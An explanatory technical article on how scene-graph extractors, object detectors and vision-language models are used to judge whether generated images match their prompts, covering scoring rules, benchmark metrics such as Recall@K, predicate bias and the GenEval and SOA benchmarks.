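# Scene graphs and object detectors as automatic judges of generated images

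## What a scene graph is and how it is used to check a picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The picture often doesn't match the prompt. An object may be missing, a colour may be on the wrong thing, or two objects may be in the wrong places. People can spot these faults by looking, but this is slow and costs money, so researchers have built programs, called automatic judges, that check whether a picture matches its prompt. Many of these judges convert both the prompt and the picture into scene graphs, which describe their contents in the same form, and then compare the two.

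A scene graph lists the objects in a scene, their attributes and the relations between them. Each object is a node, and each relation is an edge that runs from one object to another. An attribute, such as a colour or a material, belongs to a single object. Johnson, Krishna and colleagues brought the idea into computer vision in 2015 with *Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs*, because they wanted to search photographs with requests like "man holding fish and wearing hat on white boat". They defined a scene graph as a pair G = (O, E). O is the set of objects, each with a class ("boat") and a set of attributes ("white"). E is the set of edges, each made up of an object, a relationship type and another object. The definition doesn't refer to a particular picture, so the same format can hold the content of a sentence or a photograph. A separate step, grounding, assigns each object a box in an actual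 picture. Programmers of games and drawing software use "scene graph" for a different structure, a tree of shapes in which an operation on a parent also applies to its children.

An edge can be written as a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as (dog, on, sofa), where the predicate names the relation. Order matters, which *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog". Its dataset contains human-made scene graphs for about 108,000 photographs, with an average of 21 objects and 18 relations per photograph. A prompt usually mentions two or three objects, so the full graph of a picture is nearly always larger than the graph of its prompt, even when the picture is exactly what the user wanted.

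### The extract-and-compare procedure

The first step is to turn the prompt into a graph. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) did this for captions with a grammar parser and nine hand-written rules, one of which turns "young girl" into the object "girl" with the attribute "young". It graded machine-written captions by comparing them with captions written by people, without using the picture. Language models can now do the parsing. *Graph2Scene* (2026), for instance, uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, to break a prompt into objects and typed relations before generating the image.

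Next, a vision model extracts objects and relations from the finished picture to build a second graph. A program then matches the two graphs and reports the differences. Extractors differ considerably in how they work and how often they err, as the next section explains.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SG-Adapter*, used scene graphs to test an add-on they had built for the image generator Stable Diffusion, meant to keep each relation attached to the right objects. They asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to list the objects and triplets in each generated picture. Then they computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the picture's list and the prompt's list, which is the number of items in both divided by the number in either. Plain Stable Diffusion scored 0.673 on objects and 0.526 on relation words, but 0.157 on whole triplets. If a prompt has a man holding a cake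 and a woman holding an apple, a generator can draw both people and both foods but put the cake in the wrong hands, and comparing object lists would not reveal the error. The test covered only 20 scenarios, but the gap between the object and triplet scores is wide.

Matching graphs requires a rule for what counts as the same. Anderson and colleagues accept two words if they share a base form or if the dictionary database WordNet lists them as synonyms, so "couch" can match "sofa". They give no partial credit for a triplet with one wrong element because, they argue, words like "on" and "in" are too common to deserve credit when they join the wrong objects. *Graph R-CNN for Scene Graph Generation* (2018) describes the same all-or-nothing rule in tests on photographs, and adds separate credit for single objects and predicates. Another option, which comes up again with PSG-Bench, is graph edit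 distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other.

The comparison can find six kinds of fault: a missing object, a wrong object, an extra object, a wrong count, a wrong attribute and a wrong relation. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026) has a similar list and illustrates a wrong count with a picture of three cats generated from the prompt "two cats on a red sofa". A program can have trouble recognising a wrong object. If the generator draws a cat instead of the dog in the prompt, comparing names yields one missing dog and one extra cat, and only the cat's position suggests that it replaced the dog.

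Some faults in generated pictures do not fit into a scene graph. In *Benchmarking Image Generators on Open-Vocabulary Scene Graphs*, Schroeder and Smith labelled 20 generated pictures by hand and needed codes for "ambiguous" objects, which were too malformed to recognise, and "blended" ones, such as a dolphin and a mermaid merged into one body. An extractor has to either name such an object or leave it out, and in both cases the graph does not show the fault.

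Whether an extra object counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the check. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) distinguishes additions from failures to follow the prompt, with examples such as a horse that is repeatedly drawn with a rider nobody requested. In practice, the choice of score determines whether additions are penalized, because each extra object lowers IoU but doesn't change a count of the requested objects.

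### A dog, a sofa and a lamp

The graph for the prompt "a dog on a sofa, and a lamp to the left of the sofa" has three nodes (dog, sofa, lamp) and two triplets, (dog, on, sofa) and (lamp, left of, sofa). A generator draws a picture, and an extractor returns the objects dog, sofa and cushion, with the single triplet (dog, in front of, sofa).

Recall is the share of requested items that appear in the extracted graph. Two of the three requested objects appear, so object recall is 2/3. Neither of the two requested triplets appears, so relation recall is 0/2. Precision, the share of extracted items that the prompt requested, is 2/3 for objects and 0/1 for relations. The two object lists share two names and contain four different names between them, so their IoU is 2/4. Anderson and colleagues would pool all the items, which gives five in the prompt, four in the picture and two matches. Precision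 is then 1/2, recall is 2/5 and the F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.44. The same picture can score 0, 0.44, 0.5 or 0.67 depending on the rule, so a reader needs to know which rule produced a given score.

The missing lamp also contributes to the zero for relations, so the same problem is counted twice. Without a lamp in the list, (lamp, left of, sofa) cannot match, whatever the extractor does with the rest. In their tests of extractors, Lorenz, Schön and colleagues (2024) measure this effect in *A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics* by computing the highest relation recall possible given the objects found. Here that maximum is 1/2.

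Each of the three differences has two possible explanations:

| Difference | If the generator erred | If the extractor erred |
|---|---|---|
| No lamp in the extracted list | The picture has no lamp | A lamp is there, and the extractor failed to find it |
| A cushion that the prompt never mentioned | The generator added a cushion | There is no cushion; the extractor mistook the arm of the sofa for one |
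| "In front of" where the prompt has "on" | The dog is on the floor before the sofa | The dog is on the seat, and the extractor chose the wrong predicate |

A third reading of the last row is that the two predicates may both be fair descriptions, since a dog on the seat of a sofa is on the sofa and also in front of the backrest. The survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) notes that human annotators also differ in the relations they give for the same pair of objects. The prompt parser can also make mistakes. If it treats "a sofa" and "the sofa" as two pieces of furniture, the judge will check the picture for a second sofa.

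### Missed objects, false detections and the confidence threshold

If the extractor misses an object that is in the picture, the judge can mark a correct picture wrong. The extractor can also make a false detection, reporting an object or relation that the picture does not show. This can cause the judge to pass an incorrect picture. For example, if the prompt asks for a lamp and the extractor mistakes a vase for one, the judge will pass a picture that has no lamp.

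Researchers also use precision and recall to measure these errors, but they compare the extractor's output with the real content of the picture instead of the prompt. Suppose a person looking at the picture sees a dog on a sofa, a lamp to the left and no cushion. The extractor found two of the three objects, so its own recall is 2/3, and the judge has failed a picture that matches the prompt. Now suppose the person sees a dog on the floor in front of a sofa, a cushion and no lamp. The extractor's recall and precision are both 1, and the judge is right to fail the picture. The judge gives the same scores in both cases, 2/3 for objects and 0 for relations, so somebody has to look at the picture, or at least a sample of pictures like it, to tell them apart.

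An object detector gives each object it reports a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the judge discards everything below a chosen threshold. Suppose the detector gave the cushion 0.35 and the lamp 0.27. A threshold of 0.3 then produces the list in the example. Lowering it to 0.25 brings back the lamp but keeps the cushion, while raising it to 0.4 removes the cushion but still leaves out the lamp. If the lamp is real and the cushion is not, no threshold gets both right. A lower threshold tends to mean fewer missed objects and more false detections. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, use 0.3 for most of their checks and 0.9 for counting, because their detector tended to report too many low-confidence boxes when a picture held several objects of one kind.

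A vision-language model that writes out a list has no visible threshold, but its instructions partly determine what it includes. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4V for only salient objects, without the background, so the model had to decide whether something like a lamp in the corner was salient. They also had it choose all names from a list of 30 objects and 8 predicates. *RL-RIG* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions with the later model GPT-4o, but allows only the names in a reference picture's own graph. If the allowed names in the example were "dog", "sofa", "lamp", "on" and "left of", the model could not include the cushion or use "in front of". It would have to choose "on" or "left of" for the dog, or leave the relation out. Short lists make matching easy, but they also push the extracted graph towards the expected answer.

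In *Using Scene Graph Context to Improve Image Generation*, Tripathi, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2019) checked spatial relations without an extractor. Their generator planned a box for each object before drawing, and they computed the fraction of requested spatial relations that held among the planned boxes. Their model scored 0.54, against 0.51 for an earlier model. This checks only the plan, and the drawing may not match it. They paid people to look at the pictures for relations such as "holding", which can't be determined from boxes.

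### Why FID and CLIPScore cannot name the missing lamp

Two older scores are still in wide use, and neither produces a list of faults.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A neural network turns each picture into a feature vector. FID treats each set's vectors as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians: ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). A lower score is better. The formula doesn't use the prompt, and it can't score a single picture. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), FID can also differ from human judgments and behave inconsistently across sample sizes. Results from Shen and colleagues show that it reflects relations poorly. Their modified version of Stable Diffusion had a slightly worse FID than the original (26.2 against 25.0), but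 it scored much higher on whole triplets (0.623 against 0.157) and received 77.6% of users' choices for accurate relations.

CLIPScore does use the prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) built it on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions to place each picture close to its caption in one vector space. CLIP turns the picture into a vector v and the text into a vector c, and the score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0). The cosine rarely exceeds 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads most scores between 0 and 1.

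The score reacts to a wrong object. When Hessel and colleagues swapped one noun in a correct caption, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", the true caption got the higher score in 87.2% of pairs. But *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) reports that changing only the verb hardly moves the score. *MSD-Score* (2026) attributes such weaknesses to pooling each input into a single vector, which obscures missing attributes and incorrect relations. Even a perfectly sensitive score would be a single number, so a low value for the dog-and-sofa picture would not show whether the lamp, the dog's position or the style of the drawing was responsible. One can score "a lamp" against the picture separately, and Schroeder and Smith use CLIP in roughly this way, with short captions for single objects and relations, but this requires first splitting the prompt into a graph.

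### What "without human labelling" means

These judges learn from pictures that people have labelled. Descriptions of them often stress that they need no human labels, but this is true only of the pictures under test. Many object detectors learned from COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs in which paid workers marked 2.5 million objects. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports that it took about 20,000 hours to identify which kinds of object each photograph contains and another 10,000 to mark every instance. Outlining the objects took over 22 hours per thousand, or about 55,000 hours more. More than 33,000 people contributed to the scene graphs of Krishna and colleagues.

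The judge is limited by the gaps in that work. Tripathi and colleagues criticize Visual Genome's labels as incomplete and noisy, and a relation clearly visible in a photograph may be missing from its graph. COCO has a fixed list of classes that includes dogs and couches but not lamps, so a detector limited to those classes would report the lamp missing from every picture.

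## How models turn a picture into a graph, and their errors on photographs

Researchers train and test scene-graph generators on photographs because those are the images people have labelled. Judging generated images involves either one of these generators or a general vision-language model doing the same job, so the model's errors on photographs are a reasonable first guide to its errors as a judge. The best generators of 2026 still miss about half of the labelled relations when they have to find the objects themselves, and their mistakes tend towards the relations people label most often in photographs.

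### Neural Motifs, step by step

Many generators work in two stages: an object detector finds the objects, and a second network then predicts how they relate. Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Motifs*, built a version that researchers still use as a baseline. It splits the probability of a graph G, given an image I, into three factors:

Pr(G | I) = Pr(B | I) × Pr(O | B, I) × Pr(R | B, O, I)

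B is the set of boxes, O is their class names, and R is the relations between them. The generator works through the factors in that order, using the results of earlier factors in each later one.

The boxes come from Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of the picture and gives each one a feature vector (a list of numbers describing its appearance) and a probability for every class. Several proposals usually surround the same object. The generator measures the overlap of two boxes by their IoU, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. When two boxes of the same class have an IoU above 0.3, it keeps only the one with the higher probability for that class. It passes 64 boxes to the next step.

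To name the boxes, the generator sorts them from left to right and runs them in both directions through an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Each box's representation then includes information about the others. Another LSTM names the boxes one by one, taking the previous name into account. It may label a blurry shape "fork" because there is a plate next to it.

Next come the pairs. With 64 boxes there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible subject-object pairs. For each pair the generator combines the features of the subject, the object and the smallest box that encloses both into a vector g. It then scores the predicates:

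Pr(predicate | B, O) = softmax(W g + w(subject class, object class))

W is a matrix of learned weights, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across 50 predicates and "background", which means no relation. The last term is a stored set of numbers, one per predicate, for each pair of class names, so it doesn't depend on the picture once the generator has named the two objects. If the training photographs often show a dog on a sofa, the pair (dog, sofa) raises the score for "on" by the same amount in every picture, wherever the dog is.

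Finally, the generator keeps one predicate for each pair and ranks the triplets by confidence. This long list has no natural end, so anyone using the generator as a judge has to choose a cutoff. In *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020) needed finished graphs for an image search, so they discarded every box with a class probability below 0.1 and every pair classified as "background".

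When Neural Motifs runs on detected boxes, it assigns "background" to every pair that doesn't overlap, because nearly all the labelled relations in its training data join overlapping boxes. Zellers and colleagues calculated that a perfect classifier working under this rule could still find 91% of the labelled relations, so the rule has little effect on the benchmark. But in the example of the dog, the sofa and the lamp, a lamp that stands clear of the sofa could never get an edge to it. A judge built this way would fail every such picture, including the correct ones. Tang and colleagues dropped the rule in their own version.

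Errors also spread from one step to the next. In one photograph that Zellers and colleagues show, the detector failed to find a house, so the graph lacked five relations.

### Recall@K, mean Recall@K and the test modes

The standard score for these generators is Recall@K, or R@K. Take the K most confident triplets for a photograph, call them X, and let G be the set of triplets that people labelled. Then

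R@K = |G ∩ X| / |G|

and the score for a dataset is the average over its photographs. K is usually 20, 50 or 100. A triplet counts as a match if all three words are right and if the boxes of both the subject and the object have an IoU of more than 0.5 with the human-drawn boxes.

A generator can do well on this score by getting the common predicates right. Mean Recall@K (mR@K) is the average of the recall for each predicate. Suppose a photograph has ten labelled relations, of which eight are "on", one is "riding" and one is "holding". A generator that finds all eight "on" relations and nothing else has a recall of 0.8 but a mean recall of (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33.

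Neither score penalizes false detections. Photographs in VG150, the usual cut-down version of Visual Genome, average 5.7 labelled relations each. A generator that found every one of them would fill about 44 of its 50 places with triplets that nobody had labelled, and it would score 100%. Lorenz and colleagues, in their review of the metrics, justify using recall on the grounds that nobody has labelled which relations are absent. They also offer a stricter variant that allows only as many triplets as there are labels.

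Missing labels make precision hard to measure. Lorenz, Pest and colleagues (2024), in *A Fair Ranking and New Model for Panoptic Scene Graph Generation*, list three reasons why a photograph may lack the label "holding" for a person and a bottle. The person may not be holding it, the annotator may have forgotten the label, or the annotator may have written "drinking" instead. The last case must be common, because 97% of the labelled relations in their dataset have just one predicate. We therefore learn little from these tests about how often a model reports relations that aren't in the picture, which are the errors that make a judge too lenient.

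Scene graph generators are tested in two main modes. In PredCls (predicate classification), the generator receives the correct boxes and class names and predicts only the relations. In SGDet (scene graph detection), it receives only the picture. An intermediate mode, SGCls (scene graph classification), supplies the boxes but not the names. A judge always works under SGDet conditions, because nobody has drawn boxes on a newly generated picture.

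Neural Motifs scored an R@50 of 65.2% in PredCls, 35.8% in SGCls and 27.2% in SGDet. Its score fell by about 29 points when it had to name the objects, and by another 9 when it also had to locate them.

### The detector underneath

The usual measure of a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over all confidence thresholds and then over the classes. The detector in Neural Motifs reached 47.7% on COCO when a box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more. The same design, trained and tested on Visual Genome, reached only 20.0%. Tang and colleagues got 28.1% on Visual Genome three years later with a stronger network.

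Part of the difference must come from the classes. VG150 has 150 classes, and Zellers and colleagues found that a quarter of the labelled objects are parts such as arms, tails and wheels, and another 11.5% are clothing. Thirteen classes are for people, including "boy", "kid" and "woman". If the annotator wrote "kid" and the detector returns "boy", the test counts an error and also counts every relation involving that child as missed. A judge can accept synonyms, which would avoid some of the naming errors in SGDet, but it would still be affected when the detector misses an object such as a lamp.

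Better detectors improve the graphs a good deal. Lorenz, Pest and colleagues replaced the first stage of GPS-Net, an older two-stage generator, with MaskDINO, a more recent model that outlines objects. GPS-Net's mR@50 rose from 7.5% to 14.5%, although the design of the part that predicts relations did not change.

### Why guessing the commonest predicate works

Visual Genome contains tens of thousands of different predicates because its annotators wrote in their own words. VG150 keeps the 50 most frequent, but their frequencies are still very uneven. Zellers and colleagues sorted the relations into types and found that 50% of those labelled are geometric ("above", "behind") and 41% are possessive ("has", "wearing"). Relations that describe an activity, such as "carrying" or "eating", make up 8.7%, and nearly a third of those are "using" or "holding". Many of the labels record facts that hold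 in almost any photograph, such as that a house has windows.

Knowing the classes of two objects is often enough to guess the predicate without looking at the picture. The most common predicate for a pair of classes is right 70% of the time, and the five most common include the right one 97% of the time. Zellers and colleagues built a baseline that runs the detector, looks up how often each predicate joined the two classes in the training data, and requires only that the boxes overlap. It scored an R@50 of 60.6% in PredCls and 26.2% in SGDet, compared with 65.2% and 27.2% for the full Neural Motifs network. In SGDet, the mode a judge would use, using the picture to predict the relation therefore added one percentage point.

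Tang and colleagues trace the imbalance to several causes. Some relationships are more common in the world. For example, people carry bags more often than dogs do. Annotators also save effort by writing that a person is beside a table rather than eating at it, and people tend to say "on a bike" where "riding a bike" would be more exact. Training then amplifies the imbalance. If "on" is a thousand times as common as "standing on", an uncertain generator will nearly always do better by choosing "on". They report that earlier generators with good overall recall had a Recall@100 of 0.0 for "parked on" and "laying on".

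This bias can also produce false detections. In one of their examples, the ordinary generator labels a girl as holding a kite she isn't touching.

### Subtracting the prior, and what it costs

Some of the prior knowledge is useful. It rules out absurd candidates, and it helps with a person and a book, where "reading" is a much better guess than "eating". Tang and colleagues wanted to keep this help and remove the pull towards vague predicates. Their method needs no new training. It runs the generator twice on each pair and subtracts:

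y† = y(x, z) − y(x̄, z)

Here x stands for the visual features of the two objects, z for their class names and y for the list of predicate scores. The first run is the normal one. In the second, the method replaces x with x̄, the average features of the training set, and leaves the class names and the rest of the scene unchanged. The second run therefore gives the scores the generator would produce for "some dog and some surfboard" in that setting. Subtracting these from the first run's scores leaves the effect of this particular dog. If its legs are straight, "standing on" gains more than "sitting on".

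They applied the method to their own retrained version of Neural Motifs. In PredCls, mR@50 rose from 14.6% to 25.5%, while ordinary R@50 fell from 66.0% to 46.2%. In SGDet, mR@50 rose less, from 5.5% to 8.2%, and R@50 fell from 32.1% to 16.9%.

The fall in recall overstates how much worse the predictions became. Tang and colleagues examined the triplets that had turned from right to wrong and found that many had changed from "on" to something more specific, such as "standing on" or "parked on". These may be better descriptions, but the test counts them as errors because the annotator wrote "on". Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method overuses action words. In one photograph, it describes a pole as "holding" a sign, where "on" would be more natural.

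A simpler remedy is to give rare predicates more weight in training. This raised mR@50 in SGDet to 8.4%, slightly more than the subtraction did. But its recall on subject-predicate-object combinations absent from the training data was 0.0%, compared with 2.3% for the subtraction. Tang and colleagues conclude that reweighting destroys the useful knowledge along with the harmful part.

The choice between a debiased and an ordinary extractor affects how a judge's comparison program has to work. A debiased extractor will often return "standing on" when the prompt has "on", so the program needs a rule that the specific predicate satisfies the general one. Without that rule, it will fail correct pictures. An ordinary extractor returns "on" when the prompt has "standing on", and no rule can recover the missing detail.

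### Outlines instead of boxes

In *Panoptic Scene Graph Generation*, Yang, Ang and colleagues (2022) blamed many of these problems on the boxes and labels of Visual Genome. A box around a person also contains parts of whatever is behind them. Boxes can't describe backgrounds such as pavement or sky, and annotators had often boxed the same tree or bench several times. Yang and colleagues replaced the boxes with panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to exactly one object or background region.

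The PSG dataset contains 48,749 photographs that belong to both COCO and Visual Genome. It has 80 classes for countable things, 53 for backgrounds, and 56 predicates chosen to overlap as little as possible. Annotators weren't allowed to use "on" or "in" when a more precise predicate such as "parked on" applied. The predicates include "over" but not "under", so a program that checks a prompt with "under" would have to swap the subject and object first.

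Yang and colleagues also built one-stage generators for the new task. One of them, PSGTR, has no separate detector and produces a fixed number of complete triplets, each with its own outlines of the subject and object. If a person takes part in three relations, the output can contain three slightly different outlines of that person.

The original scoring program accepted all of these duplicates, which inflated the results. Lorenz, Pest and colleagues explain the flaw with a picture of a person drinking from a bottle. A generator outlines the person twice, and labels one outline as "eating" the bottle with high confidence and the other as "drinking" it with lower confidence. The rules allow one predicate per pair, but the program treated the two outlines as different people, so it counted both predicates and gave the generator full marks.

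The corrected procedure merges outlines of the same object and allows one answer for each pair. Under it, the mR@50 scores of the one-stage generators fell sharply. HiLo, the leader at the time, dropped from 37.6% to 18.3%, Pair-Net from 28.5% to 19.6%, PSGTR from 20.8% to 11.6% and PSGFormer from 18.3% to 8.2%. After merging, HiLo had an average of 36 duplicate relations per picture and PSGFormer had 89. The two-stage generators had never produced duplicates. One of them, VCTree, reached 17.6% with a modern first stage, almost level with HiLo. DSFormer, a new two-stage model by Lorenz, Pest and colleagues, scored highest at 30.7%.

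Duplicates would do more harm in a judge than on a leaderboard. If an extractor outlines one cat three times, the judge can count three cats. If it reports two incompatible relations for the same pair of objects, the judge will accept the image for a prompt that asks for either relation.

### Open vocabularies

All the generators described so far have closed vocabularies. *Expanding Scene Graph Boundaries* (2023) introduced OvSGTR, an early attempt to open the vocabulary of both objects and predicates. *From Data to Modeling* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OvSGTR more fully.

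OvSGTR receives the picture and a text listing object names and predicates, such as "girl. umbrella. table." followed by "on. in. wears." The image network Swin turns the picture into features, and the language model BERT does the same for the text. A third network proposes objects and combines the two sets of features. OvSGTR names each object by computing the similarity between its visual features and the features of each word in the list. The user can therefore add a class by adding a word, whereas a closed-vocabulary model has a fixed output for each class. OvSGTR treats relations in the same way, using a small network that takes in the features of the subject and the object.

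Chen and colleagues tested this by hiding 30% of VG150's object classes during training. On relations that involve the hidden classes, Neural Motifs and other generators with closed detectors scored an R@50 of 0.00% in SGDet, while OvSGTR scored 15.6%. Hidden predicates were harder for OvSGTR. After training on graphs that lacked 15 of the 50 predicates, it at first scored only 0.1% on those 15, because it had learned to treat such pairs as unrelated. The score rose to 13.5% when Chen and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model trained on picture captions.

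The most relevant test for a judge is zero-shot, meaning that the model has not been trained on the test set's labels. In *What Makes a Scene?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained OvSGTR with the larger Swin-B image network on 644,000 pictures from MegaSG, a dataset they had built to benchmark image generators. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had written the relations for these pictures. On VG150, the model scored an R@50 of 45.71% when given the objects and 14.93% when it had to find them itself, so in the second case it missed about 85% of the labelled relations. Its mR@50 in that case was 4.10%, which means it missed about 96% for the average predicate. (The 2025 paper reports 45.86%, 14.61% and 4.10% for the same set-up.)

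The table compares these results with the others on VG150. All are percentages at K = 50.

| Generator | Recall, PredCls | Recall, SGDet | Mean recall, SGDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline (Zellers and colleagues) | 60.6 | 26.2 | 6.1 |
| Neural Motifs | 65.2 | 27.2 | 5.7 |
| Neural Motifs, retrained by Tang and colleagues | 66.0 | 32.1 | 5.5 |
| The same, with subtraction | 46.2 | 16.9 | 8.2 |
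| OvSGTR (Swin-B), trained on VG150 | not given | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| OvSGTR (Swin-B), trained on MegaSG only | 45.7 | 14.9 | 4.1 |

OvSGTR scored more than twice as high in SGDet when trained on VG150's own labels. Even the frequency baseline, a lookup table that picks predicates without using the picture, beat the zero-shot model by 11 points. This is probably because the tests partly reward knowing which relations Visual Genome's annotators chose to mention and which words they used. A judge doesn't need that knowledge to check a named relation, so 14.9% probably understates how well OvSGTR would do at that task, though these scores don't show by how much.

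An open-vocabulary detector can look for a lamp even though COCO's list doesn't include one, but it can also more easily report a lamp that isn't there. The judge takes the word "lamp" from the prompt, and the detector compares it with every region of the picture. Some region will always be the most similar, so only the confidence threshold stops the detector from returning a box when there is no lamp. In training, OvSGTR also receives words for things that are absent from the picture, which should teach it to give them low scores, but a vase with a wide top may still score above the threshold. A closed detector makes such mistakes too, but an open-vocabulary judge takes its list of names from the prompt, so its false boxes will tend to be labeled as the objects that the prompt asked for.

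Recall on photographs doesn't measure how often a detector reports objects that aren't there. A direct check would be to give the detector the names of things that a person has confirmed are absent from the image and count how often it returns a box.

### Vision-language models as generators in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses vision-language models that write the graph as text. Without special training, these models do badly on the standard tests. In *PSGAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, on photographs from PSG. Even with the permitted class names and predicates in its instructions, the model reached an R@100 of only 12.4% in SGDet, and 5.9% on relations that were small or close to the edge of the picture.

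PSGAgent is a 3-billion-parameter version of the same model, trained to look at a picture several times. It can take up to five rounds before answering, cropping and enlarging a region or blanking out everything except two chosen objects. The outlines for the blanking come from Mask2Former, the segmentation model that GenEval uses as its judge. In November 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that PSGAgent reached an R@100 of 50.3% and an mR@100 of 42.9% in SGDet, and 73.0% and 67.8% in PredCls. In their comparison, *SGG-R3* (2026), another trained 3-billion-parameter model, reached 47.6% and 38.3% in SGDet, and the best specialized generator, DSGG, reached 50.0% and 44.4%.

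These figures come from a cleaner dataset and use a K twice as large, so they aren't comparable with the VG150 results. The comparison with older generators is also doubtful, because Liu and colleagues seem to have used some scores from before the correction. They list PSGFormer with a mean recall of 18.7%, close to its inflated score of 18.3% and far from the corrected 8.2%.

The breakdown by predicate supports the view that the labels cause much of the bias. The untrained 72-billion-parameter model scored about the same on common predicates (12.4%) as on rare ones (11.0%). After plain training on PSG's labels, the small model scored 21.9% on common predicates and 5.9% on rare ones. PSGAgent scored 50.5% and 34.9%, a smaller relative gap.

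Precision is still mostly unmeasured. PSGAgent's main training reward counts the labelled triplets it finds and doesn't penalize extra ones, although a separate penalty applies to objects that aren't in the picture. Liu and colleagues present the extra triplets as a strength. They point to a photograph with 20 objects and only 5 labelled relations, in which PSGAgent added plausible ones such as one person looking at another. They also show an error by an earlier trained model, R1-SGG, which labelled some dirt as "walking on" itself. Someone would have to check the extra triplets against the pictures to find out whether plausible or wrong ones are more common.

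*SceneGraphVLM* (2026) reports precision for general models that wrote scene graphs from video. Under strict matching, the best of five commercial models, Gemini-3-flash, had a precision of 0.116 and a recall of 0.128 on relations, and a precision of 0.312 and a recall of 0.303 on objects. A looser matching rule raised precision to 0.156 for relations and 0.497 for objects. Even under the looser rule, only about one in six of the relations it reported matched a label, though the share that was true is probably higher because the labels are incomplete. GPT-5.4-mini had a strict precision of 0.058 on relations, half that of Gemini-3-flash, so the choice of model makes a considerable difference.

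A judge can make the task easier by querying the model about the two or three relations in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to list them on its own. But any judge that has a general model write out the whole graph, as Shen and colleagues did with GPT-4V, depends on the ability that these tests measure.

### A horse riding a man

Tang and colleagues note that prior knowledge helps a model rule out absurd candidates such as "apple wear hat". This is sensible for photographs, but people often ask image generators for scenes that no one has photographed. If a user asks for an apple wearing a hat and the generator draws one, the same prior makes the model less likely to identify the relation correctly.

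Suppose an image generator correctly draws the prompt "a horse riding a man", with the horse on the man's back. A two-stage extractor finds both objects and scores the pair (man, horse). The visual evidence adds −1 to "riding" and +2 to "under", but the stored prior for this pair of classes adds +3 to "riding" and −2 to "under". The totals are 2 for "riding" and 0 for "under", so if these were the only two options, the softmax would give "riding" a probability of 0.88. The extracted graph then contains (man, riding, horse), the reverse of what the picture shows. The training data contain hardly any cases of "riding" for the pair (horse, man), so the requested triplet will probably be missing and the judge will fail a correct picture. Subtracting the prior would leave −1 for "riding" and +2 for "under", which is the right order.

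The opposite error occurs with ordinary prompts. If the prompt is "a man riding a horse" and the picture shows the man standing in front of the horse, the same +3 bonus may be enough to make the model output "riding", as happened with the girl and the kite. A judge with this bias scores common scenes too high and strange ones too low. If two image generators differ mainly in how well they handle strange prompts, the judge will understate the difference between them.

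Zero-shot recall gives some indirect evidence of the size of the effect. In this field the term also refers to recall on triplets that never occur in the training data, even though their separate words do. The Neural Motifs model retrained by Tang and colleagues had an R@50 of 66.0% on all triplets and 10.9% on unseen ones in PredCls, and 32.1% and 0.1% in SGDet. Subtracting the prior raised the results on unseen triplets to 14.4% in PredCls and 2.3% in SGDet, which are still very low. Newer models also have this problem. In SGDet, PSGAgent has an R@100 of 50.3% on all triplets and 8.2% on unseen ones. PGSG, a model with 13 billion parameters that preceded PSGAgent, has 8.9% on unseen triplets.

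Some of those unseen triplets may be odd only in their wording, which would make the extractors look worse than they are. But they all come from real photographs, and a combination found in a real photograph is still much less strange than a horse riding a man. A generated picture of that horse would also contain any distortions the image generator had introduced.

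## GenEval: an object detector as judge

In 2023 Ghosh and colleagues released GenEval, the benchmark that made object detectors a standard way to judge generated images. It doesn't use a relation-predicting network, the least reliable part of a scene-graph generator. Its prompts are short and follow fixed patterns, so a program can check whether an image matches using a detector's boxes, outlines and class names, plus a separate test for colour. Researchers still run it in its original form. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a November 2026 paper on training image generators, reports GenEval scores from the same detector as in 2023.

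### Semantic Object Accuracy and DALL-Eval

*Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter, 2019) used a detector to judge generated pictures before GenEval did. The researchers searched the captions of COCO photographs for words that imply one of COCO's 80 object classes, generated pictures from these captions, and ran the detector YOLOv3 on the results. Semantic Object Accuracy (SOA) is the share of pictures in which YOLOv3 finds the object that the caption implies. It doesn't check counts, colours or positions. Extra objects don't lower the score, because a caption about cars on a street doesn't rule out people or dogs.

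When given the real photographs behind the captions in the same test, YOLOv3 found the expected object in only 80.8% of them, so a generator whose pictures were as good as photographs would still fail about a fifth of the time. The best generator at the time scored 50.5%, and some of its passes were wrong. Hinz and colleagues found that YOLOv3 relies heavily on surface texture and can recognise a zebra in a shapeless blob with black and white stripes. They also had 200 people choose the best of five generators' pictures for each of 5,000 captions. These choices ranked the generators in the same order as SOA averaged over classes. This supports using SOA to compare generators, but it doesn't show how often SOA is right about a single picture.

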